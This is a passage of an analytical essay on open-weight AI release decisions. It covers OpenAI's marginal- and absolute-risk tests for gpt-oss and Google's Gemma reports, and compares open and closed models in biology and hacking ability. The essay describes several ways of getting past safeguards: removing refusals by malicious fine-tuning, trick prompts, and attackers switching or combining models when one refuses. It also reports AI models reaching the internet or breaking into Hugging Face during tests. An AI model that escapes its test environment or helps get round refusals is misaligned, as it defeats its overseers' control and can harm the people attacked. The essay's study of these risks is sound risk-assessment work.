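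The lead on TroubleshootingBench is statistically significant, meaning that it is too large to put down to chance. This and OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss didn't "significantly advance" open models in biology can both be true, because OpenAI meant that the lead wasn't large enough to matter. It never said how large that would be. OpenAI also reached its conclusion by looking across a set of tests, which can obscure a lead on the most important one. If an attacker can already find the facts and fails because experiments go wrong, a lead in troubleshooting matters more than a tie on written questions. OpenAI can fairly answer that every model, including o3, scored below 36.4%, the mark that separates the top fifth of human experts from the rest.

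SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model and o3. Besides the four sets of questions, it used longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek's untuned model, but less reliable and less thorough than o3. OpenAI cautioned that the browsing set-up for DeepSeek's model made the comparison with gpt-oss somewhat uncertain.

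Malicious tuning hardly helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker inside a live network probably couldn't without being noticed.

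In the five simulated networks, no model completed a break-in without help. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models got hints, but the model card reports none. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model lost track of time, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches. Better software around the model might reduce these general weaknesses after release, so the zero success rate is less reassuring than it looks.

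The study also raised doubts about one safeguard. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and didn't have its biology data cut in the same way. This suggests that the cuts removed little dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because it also suggests that attackers wouldn't gain much by restoring biology data. But they didn't try restoring the filtered documents, which they list among the methods that might make the model more dangerous.

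### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI tuned its own model for biology and gave it a browser, but it tested the Chinese models largely unmodified, using trick prompts to get past refusals. This puts the rivals at a disadvantage and exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores 50 and an untuned rival scores 48. If the same tuning would lift the rival to 53, gpt-oss adds nothing on that test, even though the published comparison would show it 2 points ahead. Wallace and colleagues therefore argue that an untuned rival that matches or beats gpt-oss is at least as capable, and they are right as far as test scores go.

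Attackers also care about how easily they can tune and run a model, not just how well it scores. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and gpt-oss has about an eighth as many. A smaller model is cheaper to run and usually cheaper to tune, so some people who couldn't adapt Kimi K2 might be able to adapt gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only source of added risk and left out how easily people can tune and run a model. Leaving this out makes gpt-oss look safer than it may be. Mowshowitz raised the same point but wasn't sure that size matters much for malicious use. It probably matters little to the rich attacker in OpenAI's study and more to a small group.

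The measured marginal risk of gpt-oss also depended on how recent the comparison models were. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss scored a few points higher on SecureBio's tests. Partway through the study, only weeks before gpt-oss came out, two other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. This lowered the measured marginal risk, and OpenAI concluded that no open model was consistently best in biology.

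Including the new models in the comparison was defensible, since they were already online and could not be withdrawn. But a few weeks' difference in timing could have changed the result. The risk OpenAI used as its baseline was also so new that there had been little time to find out whether criminals were using Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

Using o3 as a comparison favors release. The version without refusals provides more help than most attackers could get from the closed model with its safeguards in place. The effect is limited because OpenAI's second question concerned only open models, so its baseline excluded o3.

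One outside reviewer suggested that OpenAI estimate how much an attacker could achieve by putting most questions to a closed model and turning to an open one only for those the closed model refuses. OpenAI declined, explaining that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its biology tests, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That's a fair reason not to run the test, but it also means the study can't show how much a model that never refuses would help someone who already has access to a better one that sometimes refuses.

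Finally, OpenAI may not have found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and gave the model simple tools. Their data included plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. People who download the weights can keep trying for years with methods that didn't exist in 2025. A better method might push gpt-oss over the threshold in the absolute test, but it would matter less for the comparison because it would probably improve the rival models too.

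### Below a threshold that nobody outside can see

OpenAI's argument on the absolute test relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. The tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most evaluations and about level with it on the rest, so OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss should be below High too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed.

But o3 was close to the High threshold in biology. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, o3 had beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests where OpenAI compared them. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct laboratory procedures. Less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated another closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. So gpt-oss was nearly as capable as a model just below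 the threshold, and its classification below High depended largely on being poor at correcting laboratory procedures.

METR pressed OpenAI on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on more material about faulty procedures, to see whether it would improve, and added TroubleshootingBench as a second check. gpt-oss still scored below the experts on both tests, which is the best evidence that it hadn't reached High.

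METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI adopted nine by its own count. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered one more, about OpenAI's criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI received 22 recommendations in total from its outside reviewers, who also included SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and acted on 11.

The most important recommendation here concerns criteria. METR asked which scores would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High, and why. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning levels fixed in advance, but didn't disclose them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below human experts on two tests, but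 not that it scored below OpenAI's thresholds.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that concerned catastrophic risk and how to measure the model's dangerous abilities. It didn't ask METR whether it should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions didn't change. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its experiments in response to criticism, but it isn't an independent endorsement of the release.

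OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps a novice, but the study scored models on questions and compared the scores with those of experts. It didn't include an experiment in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without gpt-oss. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how much the model would help a novice.

Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but saw about a 25% chance that people would later regard gpt-oss as High. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance. A 25% chance of having misclassified the model is large for a release that nobody can reverse, and it shows how much OpenAI's "no" to the first question depended on judgement.

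### A rule that can be used again

Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of open-weight releases, called OpenAI's pair of tests "the right rule", provided that a bad result on either would have stopped the release. He liked that OpenAI set an absolute limit on risk as well as a limit on added risk, and that it tested a maliciously tuned model against both. He also accepted that matching a danger someone else has already created doesn't make the world much more dangerous.

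His doubts were about what happens when companies use the rule repeatedly. As careless developers publish stronger models, the rule lets everyone else do so too, and much depends on what counts as a "substantial" step. In one of OpenAI's charts, he saw "a potentially substantial jump" over existing open models where OpenAI saw a small one. He said OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because it wasn't better by enough to matter, and that the next company could do the same.

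He conceded that OpenAI's small step wouldn't cause further ones if Meta and the Chinese developers were going to publish whatever they liked anyway. The size of the problem therefore depends on whether other developers respond to each new baseline.

Mowshowitz still considered the release a huge mistake, mainly because he thought the weights and the model's visible reasoning could help Chinese companies work out OpenAI's methods or train their own models on its outputs. If he was right, a model that added little danger itself could have helped others catch up faster, shortening the warning window for later capabilities. Neither of OpenAI's tests covers this risk, and a company that compares only what attackers can do with each model will miss any such effect. Mowshowitz was making a forecast, though, and the progress of Chinese open-weight models since then doesn't show that gpt-oss helped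 them.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for measuring gpt-oss against "a moving target", under its own internal framework and without outside oversight. Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed also appeared online, which supports OpenAI's decision to test such a version.

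Their phrase fits the comparison with other open models, because its result changed during the study, but not the High threshold for biology, which stays fixed. The complaint about oversight applies to both. METR and the other reviewers could suggest better experiments, but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant and whether to publish.

Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk of gpt-oss small but urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases might "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single clear jump. Critics of the moving baseline describe the same accumulation, and OpenAI had just used such a baseline itself. Wallace and colleagues also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and thought that developers would then need new safeguards and society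 would need stronger defences.

In principle, the absolute test prevents this. If Kimi K2 had already reached the High threshold and gpt-oss had only matched it, the comparison would have favoured release. The absolute test would still have counted against releasing gpt-oss, because a High model needs adequate safeguards and few safeguards still work once the weights are published.

In August 2025, gpt-oss passed both tests. OpenAI said that the study's results "contributed" to its decision, but didn't promise that failing either test would have stopped the release. The case therefore shows that OpenAI didn't rely on the comparison alone, but it doesn't show which test OpenAI would have followed if the results had conflicted. That question has become more pressing for hacking. The models in OpenAI's study couldn't break into a simple simulated network unaided, but 14 months later people could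 download GLM-5.3, which writes working attacks on Firefox. A new OpenAI model with the same skill might add little risk beyond GLM-5.3 and still be too dangerous by OpenAI's own standard.

### Google's shorter argument

Google had already justified an open-weight release by comparing it with existing models, though with much less evidence than OpenAI. In *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first small Gemma models, Google DeepMind wrote that larger systems were already accessible, so it expected the release to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". It concluded that the benefits for research and new products outweighed the risks.

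The conclusion was probably right, since the first Gemma models were small and, by today's standards, weak. But Google DeepMind acknowledged that it couldn't reverse the release, that the harms of open models were poorly understood, and that nobody had an established way to evaluate them. Given these admissions, "negligible" sounds more certain than the evidence allowed. Wallace and colleagues were trying to improve on the practice of estimating harm from how often the published model refused unsafe requests, and they name the Gemma report among those that did this.

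Google DeepMind used almost the same sentence for the next two generations. *Gemma 2* (2024) again expected a negligible effect despite the model's greater abilities, this time because of "larger and more powerful open models", and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeats the argument. Open models were a better comparison than the earlier "larger systems", which could have included closed ones, because people can use a downloadable model without any supervision. But the baseline still rose with each generation, and the sentence doesn't specify a level at which the conclusion would change.

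A model's size is also a poor guide to its danger, because small models improve quickly. Gemma 4, released in 2026, includes a version with about 2 billion effective parameters that roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on general tests. A company that compares its small model with larger ones from the previous year may be comparing models of the same ability.

Google could have made its usual argument for Gemma 4 as well. In June 2026, several much larger open-weight models ranked above the biggest Gemma 4 on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. But the governance section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) dropped the sentence about a negligible effect. It said that the release had required careful scrutiny of changing risks, and that Gemma 4 had gone through the same safety evaluations as Google's closed Gemini models.

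Testing an open model like a closed one is better than asserting that it adds no risk, but it can overlook that users can retrain an open model such as Gemma on their own computers, which they can't do with Gemini. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* therefore had a good case for presenting malicious fine-tuning and outside review as a step towards new safety standards for open-weight models. Other developers have also been slow to adopt the comparison with existing models. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations of open-weight models still didn't systematically compare them with the tools and models already available.

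## Whether a second model with the same capability adds risk

The claim that a second model with the same capability adds no risk depends on assumptions about how attackers behave. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for misuse to stay constant when a company lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

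The same conditions matter when a developer justifies releasing an open-weight model by arguing that another model already matches it. In real cases, most of them from 2026, each condition held for only some attackers.

### Knowing what is available

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's organisation had hundreds of staff and knew its alternatives, since other reports from the user mentioned running DeepSeek and Qwen, which are open-weight models, locally. This doesn't prove that the organisation used an open-weight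 model to plan the campaign, because people can plan a smear campaign without AI.

Other users know much less about which model they are getting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. Those customers may not all have been criminals, but the ones who thought they were using Claude were evidently relying on the name.

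Criminals also talk far more about famous models. In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the security company CrowdStrike counted 550% more mentions of ChatGPT on criminal forums than of any other model. Gemini came second, followed by Grok, DeepSeek and Claude, according to Cyber Daily. Mentions measure fame rather than use, but fame matters because a novice may never hear of the most helpful model if it is an obscure download. That novice would benefit if a well-known model became equally permissive.

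*Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, by Cisco Talos, reports that it is easy to find a model without refusals. Identifying the full range of such models is harder, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had to develop their own method to pick them out from the vast number of models on Hugging Face for *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. A famous company's release can therefore add risk by advertising a capability that was already available to people who knew where to look.

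### The cost of switching

Cisco Talos, the security research group that wrote about uncensored models, later studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed. Its report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who was looking for flaws in small applications that run inside Telegram. When one model refused, the hacker switched without much trouble to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the hacker's AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

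Another hacker in the same study didn't switch models. They knew little about programming, seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and were using AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model supplied a basic version, then began refusing further work. The hacker kept arguing with it, perhaps because they didn't know of an alternative or thought moving a half-finished project would be more trouble.

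Cost can also keep attackers on closed models. Open weights are free to download, but attackers have to find hardware to run them, and the larger models, which generally give better results, need more of it. A closed model can be cheaper if the attacker steals access to it. Anthropic describes criminals who steal API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid account. A stolen key gives them computing power at the owner's expense and makes their activity look like the owner's.

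Switching is easiest between two open-weight models of similar size, because the attacker can use the same hardware and much of the same software. A smaller model with the same score can still add risk because it is cheaper to run, a factor OpenAI left out of its comparison for gpt-oss.

### Using two models together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether pairs of models could write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 300 test cases and had GPT-4 grade the results. On its own, Claude 3 Opus, a leading closed model at the time, nearly always refused and scored zero. The table shows the results of pairing it with other models.

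| Partner model | Partner's best score alone | Score together with Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

Opus had the programming skill but refused the harmful task. Llama 2 70B usually complied but often couldn't write a working program, so each model made up for the other's weakness. Pairing Opus with another Claude model added little or nothing, because both refused. The third condition held for those pairs. Jones and colleagues also point out that extra copies of one model give an attacker nothing new in their set-up, since the gain comes from models having different strengths.

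These models are long out of date, and GPT-4 was a cheap substitute for human security experts. But imperfect grading can't explain a jump from about 3% to 43%. More recently, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) showed that help from a well-guarded closed model could close about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry skills between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

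Both studies paired a stronger model with a weaker one, so they don't directly show what happens when two models score the same. In that case, the added risk depends on whether the models have the same strengths. Suppose an attack has four steps. One model can do steps 1, 2 and 3, and another can do steps 1, 2 and 4. Each scores 75% and neither can finish the attack, but someone with both models can. If both could do only the first three steps, the second model would add nothing. A developer that compares only total scores can't tell these situations apart. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that combining gpt-oss with other models might have improved its performance in their tests.

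Attackers do use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was "increasingly" disrupting people who appeared to do so. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker relied on one service for most of the planning and programming, and turned to the other for help moving further into a particular network.

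Anthropic also describes a political hacker whose AI agents checked findings from different models. Checking with a second model can be useful even if it is only as good as the first, as long as it makes different mistakes.

None of these cases shows that the attack would have failed with only one model. The FortiGate attacker got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, and mostly failed against anything better defended. There is fairly strong evidence that combining models can help, but nobody has shown how often it turns a failed attack into a successful one.

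### Which models attackers choose

The most detailed record of one attacker's choices comes from security researchers at OALABS. In June 2026, they reported on a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The hacker used them through Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that let a model run commands on a computer. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) explains that OALABS could recover the agents' full logs because they were on a server the hacker had taken over. The Claude installation had previously belonged to a software developer, and the files contained other stolen copies.

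The hacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. Uren writes that in more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one.

The case shows that somebody with modest skills could get substantial help from closed models despite their safeguards, but not that the hacker needed closed models. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, would now provide the same level of automation, but this is his judgement rather than a test result. The case is also weak evidence about combining models, because the hacker ran most of the attacks with Claude and made only limited use of Codex, according to the OALABS summary that the forum user Tiberium reposted under *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. There is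 no comparison to show how many of the 14 companies the hacker would have breached without AI.

If Uren is right, weaker safeguards on Opus 4.5 would have made little difference to what a well-informed hacker could do. But this hacker was using closed models, so stronger safeguards on those models might at least have slowed the hacker down.

Other hackers seem to make the same choice. Those in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But that sample is skewed because Talos relied largely on logs from applications that connect to cloud-based models, so criminals who run a model privately are less likely to appear in it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Both findings could be true if individual hackers prefer the convenience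 of a closed service while sellers of criminal tools prefer a model that no company can cut off.

Discussions on criminal forums also suggest a mix of mainstream and criminal AI tools. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study of 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025, in which adapting mainstream AI services was one of four leading topics, alongside the marketing of criminal AI products.

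For many criminals, the choice of model may hardly matter. Thomas (2026) found in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled, while those with little skill found ready-made scripts more useful. The research used a database of more than 100 million forum posts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. The OALABS hacker is an exception, and forum posts may lag behind what the newest agents can do.

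Some criminals work hard to reach closed models, which suggests that they don't regard open ones as equivalent. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Someone who thought open-weight models were just as good would have had less reason to try, although stolen access also has resale value.

Only one of Anthropic's published misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that was an attempt to train another model on their outputs. The published cases cover only misuse that Anthropic detected and chose to describe. Still, if criminals are getting little help from those models, an open-weight model of equal ability would give them a great deal of help they don't have now.

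### Checking that two models match

A company can't rely on any of these conditions until it knows what the rival's model can do. Williams and colleagues note that the companies' safety frameworks don't explain how a company would find this out.

Closed models are hard to test because outsiders can use them only with the developer's safeguards in place. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester can't easily tell whether it could have given a correct answer. The developer can also change the model or its filters the next day, which makes the result out of date. OpenAI tested a version of its own o3 that didn't refuse requests, but it would need a competitor's cooperation to test that company's closed model the same way. Williams and colleagues point to one example of such cooperation, in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models.

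With open weights, testers can remove the refusals, repeat an experiment as often as they like, and study the same files attackers have. They can also assess individual skills. For instance, an overall verdict that Kimi 2.5 equalled the closed models of its time would have hidden its weakness at finding and exploiting flaws.

It is harder for researchers to find out who is misusing an open-weight model than a closed one. Anthropic and OpenAI can investigate suspicious accounts on their own services, but no company has the logs of a model running on a criminal's computer. Researchers can therefore measure an open-weight model's potential to help attackers more easily than its actual misuse.

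A closed model also has safeguards to assess, and the company's description of them may be a poor guide to how well they work. Ten recorded violations in over 1,000 sessions, many of them part of a hacking campaign, is a poor result for two companies with detailed safety policies. A rival that relied on those policies would have overestimated the protection.

Williams and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, in which a company underrates a competitor's safeguards and weakens its own in response. They think commercial pressure could encourage this, as could companies' tendency to overrate their own protections. An outside evaluator with access to both models would have less reason to favour either company, but most safety frameworks leave the comparison to the company that stands to benefit.

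### Accidents and loss of control

The three conditions apply to people who choose a tool in order to do harm, not to accidents. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, encourages a delusion, or assists a suicide attempt, that person is harmed even if a competitor's chatbot is just as likely to do the same.

The total harm from careless chatbots depends on how many people use them, so a second one can add harm even when one already exists. Suppose a careless chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year. With 10 million users, it harms about 10 people a year. If a second company with 20 million users lets its own chatbot become just as careless, about 20 more people a year would be seriously harmed. If 5 million of those users had switched from the first chatbot, the increase would be about 15 people, because those 5 million already faced the same danger.

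The number of rare failures also grows as people run AI systems more often. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. According to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Claude's instructions had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. The rate partly reflects a mistake in setting up the tests, so it doesn't apply to ordinary use. But at the same rate, ten times as many runs would include about sixty such runs, regardless of how many failures a rival's model had caused.

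For loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, each additional system is another chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If a second model has the same chance and the two are independent, the chance of at least one event is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or 1.99%.

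The second model nearly doubles the risk. But as Krueger noted, developers use similar technology, so their failures may coincide. The table shows how coinciding failures change the result.

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| The second model fails in half the cases where the first does | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Both always fail together | 1% | 1% |

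If a single failure would already be a total catastrophe, the relevant figures are in the first column of percentages. The second model then adds 0.99 percentage points when failures are independent and nothing when they always coincide. But if each failure does separate damage, correlation doesn't affect the average harm, because the expected number of failures is 0.02 in every row, twice the number with one model.

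Correlation makes things worse if two simultaneous failures do more than twice the damage of one. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems might share code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour. METR's (2026) investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for the general concern, as it found that AI agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The risk therefore depends on the number of systems running as well as the number of models published. The number of systems running need not rise if operators simply replace one model with another.

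The claim that a second model adds no risk is strongest when organised attackers already run an open-weight model with the same specific skills and the new model is no cheaper or easier to use. The people behind the campaign against Takaichi nearly fit this description. The claim is weaker for novices, who may know only the famous models and stay with whichever they tried first. It fails when the existing model is closed and its safeguards work.

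Marginal-risk reasoning is weakest for accidents and loss of control. A company whose model endangers its own users can't excuse this by pointing out that a competitor's model endangers the competitor's users. For loss of control, the company would have to show that its model could fail only when the competitor's failed too, and that the second failure would do no further damage.

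## Whether the least cautious developer has set the pace

If marginal-risk reasoning works as a ratchet, its effects should be visible by now. Developers of closed models should have loosened their safeguards after open-weight models caught up. Companies that mainly sell closed models should have published weights for models close to the best open ones, arguing that this added little risk. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks should have risen. If these changes made dangerous capabilities downloadable sooner, the warning window should also have shortened.

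Researchers have measured the window more often than anything else on that list, and their answers range from about two months to ten.

### The lag in hacking skills

AISI based its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months mainly on 70 short tasks, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacking websites and cryptography. The easiest 18 need only a technical background, while the hardest 8 need at least ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro, from China's DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

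AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. The one it describes in detail, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

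The open-weight models were cheaper. At list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 with V4-Pro, although each would probably not get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

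AISI had put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking ability seems to have shortened. But the evidence is fairly thin. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, the two ranges overlap at six and seven months, and the newer one is based on two open-weight models. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI calls them weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the closed models than the estimate suggests.

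Later in July, AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in.

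K3 was further behind at writing attack code. The agencies tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. K3 never did this, while the best American models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The American models had their outer safeguards switched off, so the test compares what the models can do, not what customers can get from them.

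The agencies didn't convert these results into months, but older results on the same network allow a rough estimate. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, reports that Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. By these dates, K3 was between five and six months behind in average progress and less than four months behind in completing the attack.

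The security company Irregular saw a similar delay on a harder set of simulated attacks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later.

### Why the estimates disagree

Most estimates of the general lag count the days between today's best open-weight model and the earliest closed model that scored as well. Epoch AI uses an index that merges many tests into one scale, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies an Epoch index to hacking alone. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another index from the same company. Mozilla's *The State of Open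 Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete.

For each of 17 tests, the forum post *How far behind are open models* measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 50%, to when an open-weight model passes the same score.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
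| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
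| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | General index | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days |

The difference between public and private questions matters most. The lag is almost twice as long on private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. But according to the forum post, private tests can also make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work less well than the originals.

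The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Both of Raschka's figures describe Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the day Moonshot published its weights, the first closed model with an equal score was 64 days old. Twenty-nine days later, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate from a release day will therefore look shorter than an average over several months.

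Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That makes the warning window somewhat longer than his figures suggest, at least for people who know about those models. Anthropic's partners, for example, could start repairing software with Mythos Preview in April, although the public couldn't buy it.

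All of these methods also measure how old a skill was when open-weight models acquired it, so they can't include skills that open-weight models haven't matched yet. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether or when open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. IAPS did make a forecast, which assumed a seven-month lag and expected Chinese models to reach the level of Opus 4.6 by September. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 was already at that level in June.

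The sources disagree on whether the general lag is shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was longest in December 2024, at almost ten months, when DeepSeek published V3, and has shrunk since. The turning points are about a month apart, so the trend depends heavily on which DeepSeek model one starts from. Raschka's lags at release don't settle the matter, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Epoch's average rose from three months to four.

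There's no clear evidence that the lag between closed and open-weight models is shrinking for general ability. There is some evidence that it's shrinking for hacking, but a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models have come closer in skill.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. The same calculation applies to hacking. IAPS cites a UK government assessment that AI hacking skills now double every four months, down from every eight.

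| Period | Doubling time | Lag | Closed models' advantage in skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 8 months | 6 to 10 months | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| Mid-2026 | 4 months | 4 to 7 months | 2.0 to 3.4 times |

On these numbers, the advantage of closed models grew while the lag shrank. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that each doubling time applies to the whole period and to the skills AISI tested. Still, it means the window can shorten because every developer is moving faster, even if none lowers its standards. A hospital that needs six months to replace old software has less time to do it, whatever the cause.

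### Who moved the open frontier

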